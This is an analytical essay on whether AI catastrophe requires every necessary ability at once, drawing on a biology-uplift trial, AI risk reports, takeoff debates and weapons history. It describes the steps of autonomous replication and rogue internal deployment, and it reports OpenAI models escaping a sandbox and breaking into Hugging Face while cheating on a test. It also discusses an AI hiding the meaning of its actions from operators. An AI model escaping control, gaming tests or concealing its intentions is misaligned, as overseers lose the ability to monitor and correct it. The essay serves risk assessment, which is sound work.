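An evaluator's list of requirements for a catastrophe can also be wrong. If it includes an ability that isn't needed, the evaluator may be falsely reassured when a system lacks it. For example, a system doesn't need to be able to escape if its owner releases it deliberately. If the list omits a requirement, a system may seem more dangerous than it is. Someone who thinks that building a weapon requires only knowledge will be alarmed by a high score on a biology exam, although buying materials and doing the laboratory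 work may be harder.

Omissions are probably common in written plans, since people who are good at a practical task often cannot explain part of what they do. They are also hard to correct, because nobody can safely attempt the full catastrophe to learn what it requires. Researchers have to study harmless work that resembles parts of it instead.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this type. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were given harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous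 biology requests. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with unlimited attempts and no instruction from staff beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant. At first sight this strongly supports the weakest-link argument, because the models did very well on written biology tests but almost everyone still failed to complete the practical work.

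The partial results are less reassuring. In growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also made more progress at 21 of the 22 procedural stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

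The O-ring calculation helps explain how people can improve at one task without finishing the whole sequence more often. Suppose success at each task is independent of success at the others, and AI raised only the success rate for growing cells, from 55.3% to 68.8%. The share of people completing the core tasks would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. In a group of this size, that is roughly one extra person, too few for the trial to detect.

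The experiment was unlikely to detect even substantial help from AI. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer people did in both groups, so the comparison rested on few successes. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. The result is evidence against a very large benefit to novices, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

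Hands-on skill appears to have been an important obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people who used AI became less convinced that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. But the models also made factual errors, and in one task they often recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid some of these errors without any advance in robotics.

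Practical skill was also scarce but not absent, since five novices finished the core tasks using only the internet. A real attempt to make a weapon would be harder than the trial, because the researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. The trial's success rate of one in fifteen therefore can't be applied to making a weapon. Still, if many people try something difficult, a few may succeed, so low average skill is weaker protection than a complete lack of skill.

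Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had little practice at getting good answers from them. Trained biologists might benefit more, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The finding that best supports the weakest-link argument therefore comes from novices using models now more than a year old.

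### Replication in parts

Autonomous replication is a useful second case because it requires several abilities. To survive outside its developer's control, a system must get a copy of its own files out, find computers to run on, set up the copy, pay for its upkeep and avoid being shut down. A system could excel at setting up software and still fail because it can't open an account with a company that rents out servers.

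This makes an overall success rate hard to interpret. Models reached 60% on AISI's simplified replication tests, for example, but very different systems can have the same average. A system that succeeds at each of the five parts 60% of the time would complete the whole sequence in about 8% of single attempts (0.6⁵). A system that succeeds at four parts 75% of the time and never at the fifth would also average 60%, but it would never complete the sequence. An evaluator has to know the score for each part and whether a system can retry the parts it fails.

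Results from 2026 suggest that some steps toward operating outside human control are no longer much of an obstacle. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped an isolated environment, although escaping once takes different skills from paying for servers and hiding for months. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission.

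A system inside an AI company also has fewer requirements. Its files and powerful computers are already there, and the company pays for the electricity, so the system may only need to avoid notice. A model's inability to earn money on the open internet therefore doesn't show that the company's own agents are safe. But the company can turn off its machines once it discovers the problem, so a small rogue deployment is far from the lasting independence that makes replication so dangerous.

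### The argument in METR's reviews

AI companies and their reviewers use versions of the weakest-link argument to decide whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to argue that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others concern whether the models are misaligned and whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent the harm. A missing ability is therefore only one of the company's reasons for confidence.

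Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would believe.

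Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it first appears. Safeguards and good alignment could in principle keep protecting people as models improve, while a missing ability protects them only until a model acquires it. Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

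METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In May, METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, but it thought Anthropic's evidence did not support the claim. METR considered a staff survey too small and its questions too coarse, and it noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

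METR was persuaded by evidence from elsewhere that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The absence of reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have used for months, but it would be nearly worthless for one that a company had just finished training and shown to nobody.

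METR also found a mistake in the list of requirements. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could add to the danger well before then by greatly speeding research up. A model that can do only half of a laboratory's work could still bring the next dangerous model forward by months.

By August, the evidence that models lacked certain abilities was getting weaker. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for security, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but less confidently, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could therefore no longer show that a new model lacked the ability.

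METR returned to the question with much greater access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if the models have crossed the threshold, there is less room for error, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

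## What happens when the last missing ability arrives

A system can become dangerous abruptly even if all its abilities improve steadily. If a catastrophe requires several abilities, it becomes possible only when the last of them reaches the necessary level. By then, the system may be far better than it needs to be at the others. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, discusses two relevant arguments. The "payoff thresholds" argument would explain why the change can be sudden, and the "uneven skills" argument would explain why the system can be so strong when it happens. AI Impacts is sceptical of both.

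### Payoff thresholds

Suppose boats get slightly better every year, until one year they can reach an island that the previous year's boats could not quite reach. People can suddenly go somewhere new, even though the boats improved smoothly. AI Impacts mentions that economic value and the ability to take over the world might jump in the same way while the underlying technology improves gradually.

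Chess is a real example of steady progress with an uneven effect. Computers gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so going from 10% to 90% takes a gain of about 760 points. At 50 points a year this would take 15 years, so either computers improved faster than usual in that decade or the percentages are rough. In both cases, more than half of the forty years' progress made little difference to who won.

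The effect is stronger when success depends on several abilities. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and a system's chance of completing each one rises by ten percentage points a year.

| Year | Chance at each step | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 70% | 17% |
| 3 | 80% | 33% |
| 4 | 90% | 59% |

The first year of progress adds about five percentage points to the plan's chance of success, and the fourth adds 26. The increase is steep but continuous, so someone who could test the whole plan every year would have warning of it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jump but is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

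### Uneven skills

To replace a person at a task, a system has to be good enough at every part of it. By the time it is good enough at the part it does worst, it will probably be much better than a person at some other parts. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. If regulators allow them on the road only once they are safe in all circumstances, the first ones allowed might already be far better than people at noticing bicycles.

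A small example shows how large the excess can be. Four abilities each gain one unit a year. Three cross their thresholds in year 0, when the fourth is still four units short, and the fourth crosses in year 4. When the set is complete, the other three are four units above what the catastrophe requires. In the notation used for arrival dates, the surplus in ability *i* is

*b*ᵢ × (*T*ₗₐₛₜ − *T*ᵢ)

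or its yearly growth multiplied by how long it has been waiting.

| Case | Years between first and last crossing | Surplus in each early ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 4 units |
| The fourth ability starts eight units short | 8 | 8 units |
| All four improve twice as fast | 2 | 4 units |
| Only the fourth improves twice as fast | 2 | 2 units |
| The other three improve half as fast after crossing | 4 | 2 units |

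Faster progress in every ability is the worst change in this table because it halves the time available and leaves the surplus unchanged. The best change is slowing the early abilities after they cross their thresholds, but a developer could do this only if it can hold back one ability while improving another.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index would rise by 56 points in four years. Each 5-point rise has matched a doubling in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. If that held over so wide a range, which is doubtful, a system would go from completing tasks that take a person one hour to completing tasks that take a person more than a working year.

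An ability that crosses its threshold early builds up a surplus only if it keeps improving. OpenAI's ratings contain a smaller example. OpenAI rated hacking High months before it rated AI research High, and in that time hacking moved up to Critical. Biology had been at High for longer but did not move up.

### More warning but a stronger system

If AI takes much longer than expected to automate AI research, people will have more time to study persuasive systems that cannot yet improve themselves. But AI will also have more time to become more persuasive, so the first system that can both persuade people and automate AI research will be more persuasive than it would have been if the two abilities had arrived together.

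The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. Knowing that a system is superhumanly persuasive helps a government little if it has no idea how to respond. If defenders do nothing after the first three crossings, they face the full surplus of four units in year 4. If they instead make each of those three abilities harder to use, raising its threshold by one unit a year, the surplus in year 4 is zero. Slightly faster defenders would prevent the catastrophe for as long as they kept it up, because it requires all four abilities to be sufficient at the same time.

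The warning also depends on somebody measuring the right abilities. Models became fairly good at getting other models to break their rules, though nobody trained them to do it. If a dangerous ability develops this way and nobody tests for it, the first ability seen to cross a danger threshold may be the third or fourth to do so, and the time left will be shorter than it looks.

### The example of coding agents

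Software development is the most familiar recent case of a gradual improvement that felt sudden. GitHub launched Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, in June 2021. Early coding agents, which work on their own, tended to compound their mistakes and did not speed up experienced developers. Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful as an agent in February 2025. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 could do much of a programmer's work, although it seems to have been an ordinary improvement on earlier versions rather than a new kind of system.

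Compounding errors could produce such a change. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. A programmer who had to check everything the less reliable agent did might reasonably let the more reliable one work alone.

But the underlying change in those nine months was substantial. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index would have risen by about 10 points, enough for AI to handle software tasks roughly four times as long. Fast progress probably explains some of the apparent suddenness.

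The change in this example also looks less sudden if one counts what people did with AI instead of what AI did alone. Programmers had been using AI for more than four years before Opus 4.5, and they supplied the planning and checking it lacked. The change was incomplete as well. Naam found a large gap between benchmark estimates and AI companies' own work, which suggests that agents could do far less in a real workplace than their test scores implied.

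If AI research followed the same pattern, AI might do most of it within nine to twelve months of writing its first substantial research paper. The evidence up to November 2026 is mixed. OpenAI had rated one model High for AI research, but METR had found models poor at designing new tests of AI. Engineering and research judgement seem to have separate thresholds, so AI could pass the first and still be a year or more from the second.

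### A missing gear

In the worked example, an evaluator could watch the fourth ability rise by a unit a year. The last piece might instead be a small change that looks unimportant until someone makes it. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page that compares versions of this argument, distinguishes this kind of change, a "missing gear", from a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough. Payoff thresholds are more general than either because they apply whatever the last piece is.

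Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) is an early source for the image of a missing gear. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have brains of broadly similar anatomy, but they have nothing like human technology. Yudkowsky thought this weakly suggested that general intelligence has a critical threshold, so that a mind becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in place. He also saw problems with the comparison. Evolution cannot build a brain around a missing part and add the part later, because every earlier brain had to work without it. The human and chimpanzee lines also separated long enough ago for many changes to have accumulated.

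Another version of the argument compares people with each other. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have been built much like a typical professor's. Yet von Neumann was far more capable, so a few adjustments to an AI's design might also make an enormous difference.

AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for survival and social success, not for the things humans are now good at, and it is unclear that humans were so far ahead of other apes at surviving and succeeding socially. Someone who deliberately tried to build a mind with human talents might get a somewhat worse version first. Human success may also owe more to language and the sharing of ideas than to individual intelligence, in which case comparing individual brains is misleading.

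Accurate mouse clicking may be a more modest example of a missing ability in current AI, since inaccurate clicks seemed to hold models back at computer use. Fixing the clicks would take no improvement in reasoning, but an evaluator who still relied on the earlier scores after the fix would badly underestimate the model.

### When people fill the gap

These arguments tend to assume that an incomplete system is useless. AI Impacts considers this usually false, because people can supply what a machine lacks. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so navigation will not suddenly improve when cars begin to drive themselves. If people can also make up for other abilities that machines lack, the effects of AI will appear earlier and build up more gradually.

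In a case Mollick describes on One Useful Thing, almost all the benefit of AI came before it could do the whole job. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The work took two days instead of an estimated twelve work-years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. The job still needed an expert because the model could not open some supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, but these gaps caused less than 1% of the errors.

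The same should hold for many kinds of misuse. A criminal who can already move stolen money needs AI only for the hacking, so the damage would begin before any system could do both. That early damage would give people some warning about a system that can do both.

But AI Impacts also says its own objection has a limit. If a computer is very fast but cannot steer safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human's steering, because a human driver can only go as fast as a person can react. When the computer learns to steer, all of its speed becomes available at once.

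Suppose a job has 100 steps, each of which takes a person eight hours and an AI one minute. The table shows the effect of leaving one step to a person.

| Who does the work | Time for the job |
|---|---|
| A person does every step | 800 hours |
| AI does 99 steps and a person does one | 9 hours 39 minutes |
| AI does every step | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Most of the time is saved while a person is still involved, as the objection predicts, but removing the person makes the job almost six times faster again. Removing the person may matter even more for scale, because the number of jobs would then depend only on the supply of computers, and no longer on how many people are willing to spend eight hours helping with each one. For a hacking campaign or an AI system spreading copies of itself, this could mean thousands of incidents instead of a few.

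AI Impacts has another reason to doubt that uneven skills cause large jumps. One kind of system replaces another all the time, so if this tended to cause large jumps, they should be common. But AI Impacts had confirmed only about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than ten years of earlier progress.

That count leaves out measures that rise above zero for the first time, and an AI's ability to carry out a particular catastrophe is arguably one of them. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure that already has a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This argument is reasonable for abilities that people can sell, but weaker for a system that has a reason to hide what it can do or for a combination of abilities that nobody wants to use.

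### Effort goes to the weak point

If one missing part is holding back something valuable, people will work hard on that part. AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres per second. If current bullets travel at only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps but value for money does not, because the much better gun also has a much higher price.

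AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is, which nobody knows for most of the dangerous abilities. Value for money is also a poor measure of danger. An expensive gun that fires at 500 metres per second is just as deadly as a cheap one that does, and an AI system capable of a takeover is just as dangerous if it was expensive to build.

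The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electrical networks, called parts that attract this kind of effort "reverse salients", after the backward bulges in an advancing military front. A reverse salient is a component that has fallen behind the rest and holds back the whole system. Thomas Edison's direct-current system had several. Engineers improved its generators, but a harder problem was the expense of sending low-voltage current over long distances. Edison's three-wire design reduced the cost, but the problem was solved by replacing his system with alternating current. Concentrated effort can therefore fail for years until someone solves the problem in another way.

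Mollick applies the idea to AI. Language models had been able to read a book and plan a good summary of it for more than a year, but they had to make slides by writing code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a picture, with readable text in almost any style. This improvement in drawing made the older skills of reading and summarising much more useful. Mollick expects many more "lurches", with little warning, and suggests that memory, learning on the job or physical action could be next.

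He does not expect each lurch to remove people from the work, since every one so far has left other weak points. Some of these have nothing to do with AI's abilities. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for results. A similar delay could protect people from a dangerous system that depended on human institutions, but not from one that could bypass those institutions.

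In the worked example, extra effort on the fourth ability completes the set sooner and with a smaller surplus. If the effort doubles the ability's growth, the set is complete in two years with a surplus of two units. Whether companies will make this effort depends on the ability. They have strong commercial reasons to give AI a better memory, but much less reason to teach it practical skills needed only for a weapon.

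### An engine without pistons

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about what an almost complete system would be like. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Because developers try to make AI useful, the slightly worse one should already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a full four years before it first doubled within a single year.

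Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI but denied that it would have almost the same effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable. He asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just versions of it that flew 80% more slowly.

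In Yudkowsky's view, an almost complete AI is like a steam locomotive without its pistons, which moves only as fast as people can push it. Once the pistons are fitted, it can reach 100 kilometres an hour, and there is no earlier stage at which it pulls a train at 20 kilometres an hour. In Christiano's view, an almost complete AI is like a weaker engine that already pulls trains.

The history of steam power gives some support to Christiano's view. Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel and were good only for pumping water. Thomas Savery, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt each produced a better kind, and it took a long time before an engine could move its own weight. But these were different designs that each worked, so their history does not show what happens when a design is missing a part it needs.

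Yudkowsky's picture is partly true by definition for a catastrophic combination of abilities, because the combination is not enough to cause a catastrophe without its last member. But pistons and boilers do nothing useful by themselves, whereas hacking or persuasion can do serious harm alone. An incomplete set of dangerous abilities is more like an engine that cannot yet pull a train but already pumps water. People would notice the effects of the incomplete set, but it is an open question whether they would learn enough from them about what the complete set could do.

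Yudkowsky gives a reason to think they might not. An AI that could hide only 95% of what its actions meant would avoid acting because its operators would catch it, while one that was certain of hiding everything would act. A small improvement in concealment could produce a large change in behaviour, and the earlier system would give no warning. This depends on the system being patient and careful. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were neither, since they acted without being able to keep it secret. They were trying to cheat on a test rather than take over, but they show that some AI systems misbehave long before they can get away with it.

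Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which neutrons produce more neutrons. A thousand neutrons will dwindle to almost none after 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but will grow to about 22 million if each is 1.001 times the size. Christiano had argued that AI that is great at improving itself will come after AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered that the interval could be a month or even an hour, because feedback can turn a tiny difference in design into a huge difference in results.

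The LessWrong post *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observed that the sharp gain in capabilities Yudkowsky expected had not occurred, even though AI companies were using AI heavily in their research. A commenter found this unsurprising, because people were still guiding the work and models could not yet judge their own progress over long periods. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This fits Christiano's claim that a moderate speed-up comes first, but it does not show how long that stage will last.

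Christiano himself has become less confident that takeoff will be gradual. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. According to another comment on the LessWrong post, he now sees only a 40% chance that the slow doubling of world output will come first.

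## Weapons that became decisive once their parts were combined

History can partly answer whether the last missing part brings sudden change. Weapons are useful examples because several important ones needed parts that matured years apart. The table lists three that worked and one that failed.

| Case | First usable parts | What came last | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed intercontinental missile | Long-range rocket (1944), atomic bomb (1945) | Light thermonuclear warhead (1954) | 9 years, then 5 more until deployment | Nuclear attack within minutes, where bombers took hours |
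| German armoured warfare | Tanks, aircraft and radio in one battle (1917) | Method and organisation (by 1940) | About 23 years | Defeat of France in six weeks |
| Precision strike | Laser-guided bombs in large numbers (1972) | Disputed | At least 19 years | Quick victory over Iraq in 1991 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons | Money and trained staff (early 1990s) | Never arrived | None | Failure |

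### Krepinevich's four elements

The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich described in 1994, in The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*, what armed forces need besides new technology. He counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, meaning changes that greatly increased what armed forces could do, often tenfold or more. Each combined four elements:

- technological change, such as a better engine or radio;
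- systems development, which turns the technology into military equipment;
- operational innovation, or a new way of fighting with that equipment;
- organisational adaptation, or units and training that suit the new way of fighting.

Krepinevich considers every element of a military revolution necessary and none sufficient by itself. A catastrophic combination of AI abilities has the same structure. Krepinevich compares the moment of change to water that cools steadily and then freezes at a particular temperature.

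The parts of a decisive weapon can take a very long time to develop. A recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, and cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers about sixty years later. Almost another century passed before they regularly forced besieged cities to surrender. By then gunmakers had lengthened the barrels and found cheaper iron, and the powder had become more powerful.

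Jeffrey Cooper, another analyst of military change, noted that almost everyone in this debate accepted that technology alone was not enough, but few agreed on which of the four elements mattered most. Historians also disagree about what came last in particular cases.

### The intercontinental missile

Within hours of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, some American officers were thinking about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, according to Gainor's *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011). Germany's V-2 rocket had impressed them because nobody could stop it in flight. But with ordinary explosives it did limited damage, and an article in *Military Strategy Magazine* argues that it needed a more powerful warhead to have a major political effect.

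Neither the rocket nor the bomb of 1945 was good enough for an intercontinental missile. The V-2 could carry a tonne about 320 kilometres, but the Soviet Union was about 8,000 kilometres from the United States. Early atomic bombs were heavy, and so weak that a missile would have had to land very close to its target. General Bernard Schriever, who led the American missile programme, later estimated that a suitable missile in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, weighed a quarter as much and had three engines.

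The United States went ahead with the Atlas missile because of the thermonuclear bomb. The first such bomb, tested in November 1952, was more than 800 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb but weighed 82 tons. A few months later the scientists John von Neumann and Edward Teller predicted a version that would weigh less than a ton and have fifty times the power of the warhead originally planned for Atlas. In February 1954 a committee under von Neumann recommended going ahead with the missile, and the air force agreed in March. Atlas first flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959.

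The new warhead also made the guidance problem easier. The old plan required Atlas to land within 1,500 feet of its target, but the committee thought two or three nautical miles would now be close enough, which allowed an error eight to twelve times larger. In the notation used for arrival dates, progress on one part lowered the threshold *θ* for another. A calculation with fixed thresholds would leave out this effect.

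Time's *Science* reported that the first Atlas to steer entirely by its own instruments landed within two miles of a target 5,000 miles away. Two miles is about seven times the error originally allowed. Earlier flights had used radio signals from the ground as a substitute for onboard guidance.

Besides a rocket, a warhead and guidance, the missile needed a way to protect the warhead from the extreme heat of falling back through the atmosphere. Tests showed that the pointed shapes engineers had expected to work would melt. In 1952 American government researchers found that a blunt shape solved the problem. Someone who had tracked only the three obvious parts would have missed this fourth requirement, which could have stopped the project.

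Gainor challenges the historian Edmund Beard, who blamed the long wait on air force officers' attachment to piloted aircraft. Beard argued that lighter atomic weapons already looked feasible in 1948. Gainor replies that Beard overlooked how much more powerful thermonuclear weapons were, which meant that missiles could be much less accurate. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*, a sociological history of missile guidance, gives politics and organisation a larger role. In his account, supporters of missiles used the hydrogen bomb, fear of Soviet missiles and new ways of running programmes to win acceptance for a weapon that many had considered too inaccurate.

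The Soviet programme complicates Gainor's explanation. The Soviet Union also approved an intercontinental missile in 1954, but its planners did not know that light thermonuclear warheads were possible, so they designed the R-7 rocket for a much heavier load. The R-7 flew in the same year as Atlas, which shows that a bigger rocket could make up for a heavier warhead, although it was harder and more expensive to launch.

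The completed missile changed the speed of nuclear war more than its potential scale. It cut the time an attack took to minutes, and there was no effective defence against it. But it did not become the main way of delivering nuclear weapons until the late 1960s.

The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a Soviet R-7 missile in October 1957 alarmed many Americans, who concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But the American Atlas was a more effective weapon, and the United States took the early lead in deploying intercontinental missiles. The R-7 had looked readier for war than it was because it was good at launching satellites.

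### A part that mattered at once

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan less than a month after the first test, using bombers rather than missiles. Anyone who dated the danger from the first nuclear-armed intercontinental missile would have been about fourteen years late.

The atomic bomb is AI Impacts' main example of a sudden technical jump with a less obvious jump in value. Explosive power per unit of mass rose far above the earlier trend, but destruction per dollar did not clearly do so. AI Impacts takes this as some support for its argument that people spend heavily to reach a valuable threshold, and that this spending offsets much of the gain.

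The atomic bomb can also count as the last part to arrive, since the United States already had bombers and trained crews. On that reading, it supports the idea that a new part has its greatest effect when the other parts are already in place. The right reading depends on whether the combination in question is a bomb with an aircraft or a bomb with a missile.

### German armour in 1940

Armies had used tanks, aircraft and radio together before 1940. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British attacked with nearly 500 tanks and many aircraft, and tried to coordinate them by radio. They broke through the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. But their commanders had no plans for exploiting such a quick breakthrough, many tanks broke down, and the radios were unreliable.

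In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks. Krepinevich argues that British and French armoured forces were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But Germany also had a method for using armour, aircraft and radios together, and units designed for it, such as the panzer division. Krepinevich calls the method and the units the operational and organisational elements, and these came last.

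The historian Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, calls the technological explanation of the victory "a complete myth". Germany had fewer and worse tanks than its opponents. Its slight superiority in the air came from a very risky decision to commit its whole air force to the first attack. Tooze thinks the Germans were largely applying classical principles of war. According to HistoryNet's review, Lloyd Clark's book *Blitzkrieg* makes the related case that tanks and dive-bombers alone did not decide the campaign.

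Germany also benefited from its opponents' choices. While German armour came through the Ardennes, Allied armies advanced into Belgium and the Netherlands. HistoryNet's review of Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* calls this advance a brilliant manoeuvre for the wrong side. *May 1940* (Murray and Knox, 2015) likewise emphasises how contingent and fragile the German achievement was. If victory depended on an Allied mistake, the German combination was not sufficient by itself.

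Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues against giving luck too much credit. German tanks had radios because General Heinz Guderian had ordered them, while the French did not have enough. The French shortage also qualifies Krepinevich's claim that both sides had radios, since an army can have a technology without having installed it everywhere a new way of fighting requires.

Reorganising around a new weapon is not enough either. The British also innovated in armoured warfare but then performed poorly (Kuo, 2021). They built brigades almost entirely out of tanks, whereas the Germans mechanised late First World War tactics that combined several kinds of troops. A list of Britain's tanks, new doctrine and new units would have made its army look much readier than it was.

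### Precision strike up to 1991

Precision strike means hitting a distant target with a guided weapon. It takes sensors to find the target, communications to pass on its position before it moves, and a weapon accurate enough to hit it.

The weapons came before the other parts. In 1972 American aircraft dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia, roughly as many as they dropped in the Gulf War of 1991. Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, did not enter American service until 1983. Aircraft that could track ground vehicles by radar and send the information to commanders were still in development in 1991, when the United States sent two prototypes to the Gulf.

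About as many guided bombs were therefore used in a long, unsuccessful war as in a quick victory. This suggests that bombs were not the missing part in 1972. But the wars also differed greatly in terrain, opponents and aims, so the comparison can't show how much the newer sensors and aircraft contributed.

Krepinevich doubted that the combination was complete even in 1991. American forces had not adopted a dramatically different doctrine or major new kinds of units, so he saw the Gulf War as an early glimpse of a revolution, like Cambrai. His later book *The Origins of Victory* describes the precision revolution as still maturing. If he is right, the operational and organisational changes took decades longer to develop than the first effective guided bombs did.

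The Soviet Union had recognised the possibilities early. Kievit and Metz trace the modern idea of a military revolution to Soviet writing of the 1970s and 1980s. According to the foreword to Krepinevich's study, published by the think tank CSBA, a Pentagon official asked him around the end of 1990 to assess whether the Soviet theorists were right that technology would bring major changes in warfare.

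### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that expected an apocalypse, had money and scientifically trained members. The best-known study of its weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect.

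Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological programme the most extensive yet discovered by any non-state group. That programme failed, but the sect's chemical weapons programme produced a nerve agent, which members released on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had hoped to cause far greater harm.

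At the launch of the CNAS study, its lead author, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, emphasised the importance of hands-on laboratory experience in biology (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). His point fits the laboratory trial in which novices with AI advice rarely finished the practical work. Aum is a harder test of the weakest-link argument because its members had more resources than the novices and intended to kill.

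The case also shows the limits of that argument. The sect failed with biological weapons but still killed people by other means, and Bleek found that repeated failures did not dissuade it from trying again. The CNAS study compared such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded (quoted in CNAS 2011). NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the sect as key evidence because there are so few cases. One failure is therefore weak evidence of how often similar groups would fail, and even weaker evidence about a group with an AI system that could help it with practical problems.

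### How strong the pattern is

These histories probably make combinations look more powerful than they usually are, because people study the weapons that worked. *Military Transformation and Legacy Forces* (Murray and O'Leary, 2002), for example, examines the German offensive of 1940 and the American air force's use of stealth and precision in 1991.

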